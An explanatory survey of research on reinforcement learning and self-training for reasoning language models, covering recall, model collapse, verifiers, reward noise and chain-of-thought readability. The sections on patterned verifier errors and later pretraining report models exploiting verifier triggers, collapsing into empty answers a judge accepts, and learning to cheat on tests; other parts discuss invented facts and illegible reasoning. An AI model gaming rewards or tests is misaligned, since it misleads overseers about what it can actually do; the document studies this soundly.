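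Reinforcement learning can improve this kind of recall too. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion weights, on trivia questions and rewarded it for correct answers. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly, allowing for differences in wording. The middle column shows the results when the model was trained only to imitate its own correct attempts, much as in STaR.

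| Test | Before | After imitating its own correct attempts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gains on the second and third tests suggest that the model got better at recall in general, not only at trivia. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A likely reason is that a model of this size never stored most of those facts. The chains of thought grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average but did not become visibly more thorough. On questions that only the trained model got right, it often just stated the answer sooner than the original model had.

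### Invented facts

A model that searches its memory by writing can also write false things. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, invented facts more often than o1. This is consistent with the evidence that reasoning improves recall, because a model that declines fewer questions can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose a model without reasoning answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 30. With reasoning, it might get 60 right and 35 wrong, and decline only 5.

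The usual reward may encourage this. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, Ma and Hewitt's reward was 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 for a response that contained the right answer among other words, and 0 for anything else. A model therefore gets the same reward for saying it doesn't know as for making up a wrong answer, and a made-up answer is sometimes right. It is uncertain whether this explains the behavior of o3 and o4-mini, because OpenAI has not published how it trained them.

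Gekhman and colleagues examined how false statements in a chain of thought affect the answer. They sampled 100 chains per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, then had the same model check every fact in them using web search. On one set of questions, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Among chains for the same question, the gap was smaller but still present.

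Keeping only the chains that recalled facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. But Gemini-2.5-Flash identified those chains by searching the web, so the information behind the improvement came from outside its weights, mostly from pages written by people.

In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro still usually gave a false answer when they failed to recall a fact, since fewer than 5% of responses were partial, unverifiable or unattempted. But the models were asked for only a short answer, which discourages them from admitting ignorance, so the figures don't measure how often they invent facts in ordinary use.

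### Four habits of reasoning

The most direct evidence about methods comes from two base models that responded differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models have 3 billion weights and scored poorly at first. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

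The researchers traced the difference to four behaviours. Suppose the player has 25, 30, 3 and 4 and must make 32.

- **Verification** means checking a result, for instance noticing that 30 + 3 is 33, which misses the target.
- **Backtracking** means giving up on an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting** means choosing an intermediate step, such as making a small number from 25 and 30 first.
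- **Backward chaining** means starting from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the player looks for a way to make 8 and finds 30 − 25 + 3.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama did. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it checked and backtracked more. Llama rarely did either, even at the end, so training had little to reinforce. Size did not fully solve the problem, since the much larger Llama-3.1-70B still rarely backtracked.

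Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on a small set of worked examples before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote examples that displayed chosen behaviours. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the improvement did not come simply from learning to write more.

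Priming worked equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so the teacher's examples had to show Llama how to look for a solution but didn't have to reach the correct one. Reinforcement learning then favoured the more useful behaviours. When the examples showed all four, checking and backtracking became more common, and the other two faded.

These examples all used Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the text Llama was trained on. They searched a large collection of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare, which fits Parascandolo's remark that people seldom write down their inner monologue. They sorted the pages by whether they showed the four behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama matched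 Qwen in reinforcement learning after training on the behaviour-rich text, but improved only a little after training on the other text.

Llama could have learned these habits from human writing, but in the experiments it learned them from text written by other models. *SkillFactory* doesn't use a stronger model as a teacher. It rearranges a model's own samples into examples of checking, backtracking and retrying, then fine-tunes the model on them before reinforcement learning. People still decide which habits the examples should demonstrate. Neither approach shows a model developing a useful habit that nobody chose for it.

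### How pretraining decides what gets reinforced

Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can say where its behavior came from. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* (2025) by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on data they could inspect.

In one study, researchers trained models on mathematical documents mixed with three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM contains short programs written by GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains its solutions in ordinary language. Each set has a recognisable style, so the researchers could tell which one a model was drawing on. After they applied reinforcement learning with school mathematics problems, the models soon wrote almost everything in one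 style.

The style a model ended up with wasn't always the one that had been most common or most accurate at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and switched to TinyGSM within one pass through the problems. Another had been trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data. It started with a similar split and more accurate TinyGSM answers, but ended up with the OpenMathInstruct1 style and lower accuracy than the first model. A model with 1 billion weights switched to ordinary language, although that had been its rarest style and TinyGSM had been more accurate at the start.

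Pretraining also largely determined how good the models became. After reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on worked solutions only from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6% on MATH-500, while one also pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. Other language models had written all three sets of solutions, so the text that mattered most here was not human-written, though it was based on problems from existing collections.

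Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the data even more tightly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million weights only on problems generated by a program. Each problem is a chain of sums told as a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

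In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the share they solved within 128 attempts (pass@128). Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations did expand what the models could solve, raising pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Much easier or much harder practice didn't have this effect. The researchers recommend choosing problems that a model fails at first but solves within many attempts. Their result may also explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion, since pretraining had probably covered school and competition mathematics thoroughly.

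The second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular setting. The data included only two-operation problems in that setting, but long problems in another. If the first setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the models' skill to it. With 1% or more, the models learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. One percent is a small share, but it amounts to about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens.

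In one experiment, mid-training on problems near the limit of the model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning, did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone with the same total computing power. Mid-training can therefore supply part of what would otherwise have to come from pretraining.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. According to Qu, this improved reasoning substantially, even in fairly early copies. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on worked examples mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while reinforcement learning directly on the saved copies could also increase the share of problems they solved when given many attempts. A model may therefore need less text than developers usually give it before it can start learning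 from its own attempts, although these copies had already trained on a good deal of text.

Some researchers have moved reinforcement learning into pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* describes how a model can write a chain of thought before predicting the next token or sentence of a document. The prediction is then scored against the document's actual text. This training produces a lot of self-generated reasoning, but every reward depends on human-written text.

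### When the reward is random or wrong

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens habits from pretraining, even a bad reward might improve a model. In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that some models became better at mathematics when the rewards were random, or when training rewarded wrong answers.

A random reward carries no information about which attempts are good. In the earlier example with eight attempts, a right attempt and a wrong one would be equally likely to receive the advantage of +1.73, so neither would gain on average. Any consistent shift toward one kind of attempt has to come from something else in the training.

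Over many random rewards, clipping could tend to make common tokens more common. Suppose it stops rewarding changes larger than 20% of a token's current probability, in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can rise only to 100%, an increase of 11%, so the upper limit never affects it, but the lower limit applies at 72%. For a token with a probability of 1%, both limits apply, at 1.2% and 0.8%.

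Accuracy would rise if the model's most common habits were also its best ones. The effect would then depend on pretraining, which could explain why only some models improved. A change can also help without containing any information about the answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, making a Qwen base model start its responses with "Alright" raised its AIME score.

One of two less interesting explanations is contamination, meaning that the pretraining text included the test problems or close copies. Training could then make a model more likely to repeat memorised answers, which would look like better reasoning. Researchers can test this with newly generated problems. If memorisation was the cause, training with a random reward should not improve results on them.

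The other is that the original model scored too low because it presented its answers badly. Even a reward for wrong answers can teach a model to put its answer where the grader checks for it. When Ma and Hewitt trained a model with genuine rewards, its TriviaQA score rose by 27.1 points when answers had to match the expected wording exactly, but by 9.9 points under lenient marking. More than half of the larger gain apparently came from how the model worded its answers.

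Many self-training experiments use Qwen models. If a Qwen model improves, a comparison with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the verifier, and repeating the experiment on a second model family would show whether the gain depended on Qwen's pretraining. Without these checks, a higher score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier's verdicts.

### Training "without human data"

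When developers describe a model as trained without human data, they usually mean only one stage of its training. SynthSmith, a system from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, generates its own programming tasks, solutions and tests. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft-Tsinghua team trains 7B coding model that beats 14B rivals* (2026), it starts by extracting features such as algorithms and data structures from 10,000 existing code examples. It expands a pool of 27,400 algorithm entries to nearly 177,000 and combines them into new tasks. Language models then propose solutions, and a majority vote among the solutions determines each test's expected output.

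The resulting model, X-Coder, has 7 billion weights and outperformed two models twice its size on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its score rose from 43.7% with 32,000 tasks to 62.7% with 192,000. For the same computing power, training on more tasks worked better than training on more solutions to each task. About 5% of the test cases were wrong, but training still worked. X-Coder needed no new human-written tasks, but it did need the existing examples that supplied the features.

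Other projects leave out different things.

| Project | What machines produced | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| X-Coder | Tasks, solutions and tests | 10,000 code examples and the base model's pretraining text |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Tasks and solutions | The base model's pretraining text and the Python language |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models | All the problems and worked solutions | Story templates and the rules for building problems |
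| Cowsik and colleagues' self-play | Programs and their outputs | A simple programming language, and real data for choosing settings |

The last two come closest to removing human text, but their models are tiny and have learned only an artificial world or general patterns. The first two can handle tasks people care about, but both started from a pretrained model.

Readers can also misjudge results if they forget the base model. X-Coder's developers argue that it can't have memorised old benchmark problems, because it was trained only on synthetic data. It scored 78.2 on an older version of LiveCodeBench and 62.9 on a newer one, while Qwen3-8B fell further, from 88.1 to 57.5. The smaller drop is some evidence for their argument. But the synthetic data was used only for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the base model's pretraining data could have included the old problems.

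## Do errors and sameness build up over repeated training?

Different faults build up when a model trains repeatedly on checked reasoning than when it trains on everything it writes, because only reasoning that passes the check is kept. Many people expect a model to get worse each time it trains on its own output, but the experiments that made this worry famous trained models on everything they wrote, right or wrong.

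### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained generation after generation on unfiltered model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that rare kinds of content disappear first, and that later generations look little like the original data and often vary much less.

The simplest case is a bell curve. Fit one to $n$ numbers, draw $n$ new numbers from it, throw the old ones away and repeat. The usual estimate of the variance, which measures spread, averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. After $t$ generations of resampling, the expected variance is

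$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2 .$$

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, a standard correction, keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero. To see how both can be true, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the variance by 0.75. Over many generations, the variance therefore shrinks in nearly every run, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant.

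The shrinkage is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of generations the shrinkage takes is roughly proportional to the sample size $n$. They also studied how a model forgets words. A word that appears once in a long text has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next text of the same length, and once absent it can't come back. A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations.

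Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, and trained the next generation on those. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about English church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data.

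### Adding data instead of replacing it

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. When each model's generated stories replaced the previous ones, later models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, prediction error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting collection, even if people didn't write it.

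A simple linear model shows why accumulating data limits the buildup of error. If new data replace old data, each generation adds one unit of noise, so 100 generations add 100 units. If data accumulate, generation $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ units, because its data are a small part of the whole. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65. A dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output falls in between. Its noise adds up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 generations and has no upper limit.

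Even when the damage is limited, some can remain. In a related mathematical setting, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that when each generation adds a larger batch than the last, the error settles above its starting level. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models also got slowly worse as data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses on faces. Whether this counts as model collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, points out that the linear model with accumulating data meets one published definition of collapse but not some others.

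Web data mix old and new text, and nobody can reliably separate what people wrote from what models wrote. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for the bell curve. If the data start with 100 real numbers and each new batch is added to the earlier ones, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every later batch is synthetic. If any fixed share of each new batch is real, the estimates converge to the true values. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

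### What a filter changes

None of the training described so far checks whether outputs are good. Adding a verifier provides that check. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 60 are right. If the verifier accepts 95% of the right attempts and 10% of the wrong ones, it keeps 57 right attempts and 4 wrong ones, so about 93% of the attempts it keeps are right.

The filter multiplies the odds of being right by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, raising them from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 14.25. If the next model reproduced the kept attempts exactly, a second round of filtering would raise the share of kept attempts that are right to 99.3%. Without a filter, the model would stay right about 60% of the time on average.

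On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, only about 9% of the kept attempts would be right. Training on them would still help, since they are right more often than the model's attempts overall. RLVR also uses the rejected attempts. A right attempt gets an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.10, and this difference of 0.85 pushes the model towards right answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random errors of this kind mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion weights.

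Real verifiers differ widely in accuracy. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting. On MATH-500, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Filtering with those error rates would raise the share of right attempts in the example from 60% to only 79%.

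A single round of training on filtered answers can help a lot. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own verified answers to multiple-choice logic questions, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 50.3% to 65.9%. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.5 points, from 68.5%. When it failed a question, sampling more answers rarely produced a correct one, so filtering gave it little new to learn from.

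The verifier's built-in assumptions matter more over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The generated digits degraded badly when no verifier filtered that output, but with one they came to look about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images.

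Yi and colleagues also proved that, in a linear model, filtered retraining converges to the verifier's estimate of the true parameters. A biased verifier can therefore improve an inaccurate model but make an accurate one worse. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2, and the verifier accepts data that fit a slope of 2.2. A model that starts at 3 will improve until it reaches 2.2, but one that starts at 2.05 will get worse as it moves to 2.2.

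### When the errors have a pattern

The filtering calculation assumed that the verifier's mistakes did not depend on how an answer was written. Now suppose that 60 of 100 attempts are right, 39 are wrong in ordinary ways, and one is wrong but contains a phrase that always makes the verifier accept an answer. The verifier accepts 95% of the right attempts and the one with the phrase, and rejects the rest. It accepts only 1 of 40 wrong attempts, compared with 4 of 40 in the earlier calculation, so it looks like a better verifier.

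| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Attempts that are right | Attempts the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% |
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 50 | 82% | 96% |
| 80 | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 26% | 99% |
| 150 | 3% | 99.9% |

The phrase becomes common because the verifier accepts it slightly more often than it accepts right answers, and this advantage grows with each round of training. Someone who tracked only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement, but an occasional check against a reliable answer key would reveal the problem.

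*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies this kind of error by planting it in verifiers for artificial arithmetic tasks. With a correct verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted answers beginning with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much an answer gained from the trigger and how often the model used the trigger before training.

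Training can lead models to exploit such weaknesses even when researchers did not plant them. In one case in the survey, a judge model tended to approve answers with a standard opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Other mistakes are harder for a model to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass developers' existing unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that in one case, weak tests raised the training score by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

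Wrong answer keys can do lasting harm, particularly when the model itself produced the wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind Shao and colleagues' finding that rewarding wrong answers could improve a model. They removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, mostly correct answers written in another form or alternatives missing from the key, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest.

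A model trained without a correct answer key scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained with a correct key, and did no better than a model rewarded only for formatting. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the base model. Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation loop in which the rewards strengthen mistakes the model already tended to make. Their result considerably weakens the claim that training works with any reward, but it does not explain why a formatting reward helps as much as it does.

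### Rewarding agreement or confidence

Some researchers have tried to train models without an outside verifier. One method samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. Another rewards the model for being confident.

Majority voting can produce large gains at first. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. Part of that gain may be misleading, because other work suggests that many of the problems were in the model's pretraining data.

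Most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose 16 attempts are all wrong and the most common answer appears three times. The other 13 attempts correctly receive no reward, so most of the rewards are right, but the only attempts rewarded are the three that agree on a wrong answer.

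Training then strengthens whichever answer was most common, because the reward is based on agreement, not correctness. If a model gives the right answer 50% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, the right answer takes over, but if the figures are reversed, the wrong one does. In one study, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. If training made every majority permanent, accuracy would end at 74% and 27%. These are not strict limits, because learning from one question can change the majority answer to another.

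In one study, every internal reward eventually broke down with larger training sets, and even the most stable one had done so by about 1,000 steps. In a majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. In another run, accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. This can happen because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself.

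Self-rewarded training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve without lowering its average accuracy. Across three models, it removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added the ability to solve only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

Confidence rewards have a similar weakness, since a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues recommend a judge that stays fixed while the model changes. But in one experiment, the model learned to exploit a fixed copy of its own confidence score after about 100 steps, while a score that changed with the model kept working for 150 steps. The changing score failed in longer runs elsewhere. A fixed judge evidently helps only if its verdicts depend on whether the answer is right.

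A small amount of outside checking helps much more. When researchers accepted a majority answer only if it passed a check with a Lean proof, three models did about as well as they did with true answer keys. One averaged 35.4 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 with the answer keys. In another experiment, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully. Liu and colleagues note that some self-play systems occasionally need correct answers from outside to recalibrate the model's marking.

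### Losing variety when the answers are right

A perfect verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training data but doesn't preserve variety among correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 80% of the time and by geometry 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts both. Each round of training uses a limited number of attempts, so the mix drifts by chance. Once a round contains no geometric solutions, an idealised model that copies its training data never writes one again.

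This is the same process that eliminates rare words. Shumailov and colleagues' analysis implies that the model has an 80% chance of ending up with only algebra and a 20% chance of ending up with only geometry. Its accuracy on this problem never drops, but it may later need geometry for a different problem.

Researchers often measure variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and near zero when one is almost certain. Cui and colleagues (2025) highlighted that entropy falls during reinforcement learning and that accuracy stops improving as entropy approaches zero. Some of this fall is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes produces less varied text. The fall becomes harmful when useful alternatives disappear too. If training cuts the chance of a good approach from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of seeing it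 at least once in 16 attempts falls from 15% to 1.6%. If all 16 attempts become the same, they earn the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO.

One remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, but this also rewards useless random variation. Another is to loosen the clipping limit so that rare tokens can become common faster. ProRL did this, but the problems its model could no longer solve still outnumbered those it had learned to solve. Chen and colleagues had more success by training only on problems where every attempt had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's.

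Entropy is also an incomplete measure of a run's health, because a model can lose entropy either by dropping its mistakes or by settling on one. Gupta and Joshi advise researchers not to rely on it. Changes to the algorithm can't replace a good verifier. Zhu and Kang tested several published improvements with an answer key that was half wrong. None did clearly better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored at least 3 points below GRPO with a correct key.

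### Reasoning that enters later pretraining

People publish model-written text on the web, and developers collect it to train the next model, so the loop involves many companies' models. DeepSeek said that the pages used to pretrain V3-Base contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, but it did not give their share of the data. That share is hard to measure because, as Turgeman and Tirer note, nobody has a reliable way to detect generated text.

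Most research on model collapse follows one model that learns from itself. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that far less work covers models that learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that the pattern of connections between models affects whether they collapse. In one example, four models learn from each other and from a fifth that never changes, and none collapses. After a small change to the pattern, every model depends on unstable sources and all of them collapse.

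Published reasoning differs from the raw output in these models because people tend to post answers they find useful or impressive. This selection is a weak and biased filter. If Yi and colleagues' result applies here, later models would drift towards what people like to share, which is not always correct.

Even a small amount of bad reasoning in training data can harm a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on another model's chains of thought, 1.2% of which showed that model cheating on its tests. The researchers then trained the six models with reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, two had begun to cheat, and their real performance collapsed. The risk from web text is probably smaller, because deliberate distillation gives such examples far more weight than they would have among trillions of pretraining tokens.

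Model-written reasoning also complicates comparisons between base models and versions of them that have had further training. If a base model was trained on another model's chains of thought, some of its ability came from that model's reinforcement learning. If the base model then matches its further-trained version on pass@k, the result may show that the further training added little, but it does not show that human text alone was enough to produce the base model's ability.

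## Does the reasoning stay readable and human in form?

When a verifier checks only the final answer, a chain of thought in clear prose and one in a private shorthand get the same reward if they lead to the same answer. Training could therefore change how a model writes even while its answers improve, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to learn how the model works.

### Why the wording can drift

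Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a version of this point. Write $x$ for a problem, $z$ for a chain of thought and $y$ for the correct answer. The expected reward is the model's probability of giving the correct answer, added up over every chain that could come before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

If two chains of reasoning lead to the correct answer equally often, the model can shift all its probability from one to the other without changing how often it answers correctly. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human writing and the model's. They prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets no upper limit on this drift, whereas fine-tuning on worked examples does. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict a fixed set of texts, and the loss would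 become very large if the model gave any of them almost no probability.

A text can still be easy to read when drift in this sense grows without limit. Suppose people write "so" half the time and "hence" the other half, and both lead to the right answer. A model that writes "hence" once in 1,000 times has drifted by 4.0 bits, and one that writes it once in a million times has drifted by 9.0 bits. The drift keeps growing as "hence" becomes rarer, but a reader would notice only that the model nearly always writes "so".

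Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. The proof supports this conclusion less than it seems to. To get the highest reward, a model must always give the best answer. Human writing contains other answers too, so drift becomes infinite as the model stops giving them, even if its reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but reply that on problems most people get wrong, typical human reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words in the reasoning had changed their meaning. But the model could write like the few people who get such problems right, whose reasoning is unusual but readable.

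### What holds the wording in place

The base model learned to write from mostly human text, and reinforcement learning can strengthen an odd expression only after the model has produced it. GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so even a useless phrase can spread because it happened to appear in a few correct attempts.

A penalty for diverging from the base model also protects the wording, because the ideal model under that penalty produces correct solutions in the same proportions as the base model, and so keeps their style. This protection can be weak in practice. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and regularly replaced the reference model with a newer version of the model being trained.

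Starter examples, like those DeepSeek gave R1, change the style of a model's reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning. Developers can also reward readability directly, as DeepSeek did to stop R1 from mixing languages.

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly these two. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. A 200-word chain meant to be in English but containing 20 Chinese words would earn 0.9.

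To test whether this reward hurts performance, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language mixing increased during training without the reward but stayed stable with it, while mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly. Sullivan and Koller cite the drop in programming scores as support for their theorem, but the drop is small and comes from one distilled model with 7 billion weights. They also doubt that mixing languages is drift, because bilingual people do it too.

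Other models besides R1-Zero also mix languages in their reasoning. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, its distilled versions, several Qwen models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. When the question was in English or Chinese, the reasoning mostly stayed in that language, but questions in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese produced much more mixing. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights reasoned about Arabic logic puzzles in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

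Harder problems produced more language mixing. Wang and colleagues identified the language of each line and calculated the entropy of these labels, which is zero when all lines are in the same language. For the same Llama model, the entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Some of this increase could be measurement error, since harder mathematics has more lines of symbols, whose language is hard to identify.

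Imitation can also increase language mixing. On the logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B had an average entropy of 0.07 before it was trained on R1's text and 0.23 afterward. R1 itself scored 0.15, so Llama mixed languages more than the model it imitated. Sullivan and Koller proved that fine-tuning on examples limits drift, but the limit evidently allows this increase.

Wang and colleagues then blocked every token outside a chosen script, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. On Hindi questions, forcing the reasoning into the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, while forcing it into Hindi script gave the lowest accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them. The benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, not from switching between languages. A Hindi speaker who wants to follow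 the reasoning faces a trade-off, because the version in Hindi script is more likely to be wrong.

### How common illegible reasoning is

Some reasoning is unreadable in any language. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found while testing the OpenAI model. The fragment includes the line "Ear illusions." and unfinished phrases around stray quotation marks. In Sullivan and Koller's own experiments, when the base model could not already do the task, its language drifted more under RLVR than under fine-tuning on examples. If this also holds for larger models, the strangest writing should appear on the problems where training adds the most ability.

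In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade chains of thought from five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. It scored each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

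| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Each lost point lowers a chain's score by 25 percentage points, so R1's average of 99.2% means that at most about 3% of its chains had any legibility fault. For Qwen3 235B, the maximum is about 11%. These rates are low for models trained to reason.

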